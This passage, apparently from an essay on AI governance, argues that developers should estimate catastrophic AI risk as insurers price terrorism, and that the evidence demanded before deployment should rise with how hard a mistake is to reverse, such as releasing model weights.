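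Requiring companies to estimate the risk would be less drastic than requiring them to disprove it. The US government has for years made insurers put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The first estimates would be rough, and nobody has data on AI catastrophes, whereas insurers can learn from many past terrorist attacks. But a company that had to write down a number and its reasons would give critics something more specific to challenge than a general assurance of safety.

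The standard of evidence should also be higher where a mistake is harder to reverse. An agency that connects a model to a document library can disconnect it the same day, so decent test results and close monitoring are reasonable requirements for starting. A developer that publishes the weights of a capable model can never withdraw them, and an agency that trains one model on every compartment's secrets can remove the information only by discarding the model. Both should have to produce their evidence before they act, to a standard that someone else has set in advance. That standard should specify which attacks the system must survive and for how many hours, and it should require testers who have already succeeded on an unprotected copy.
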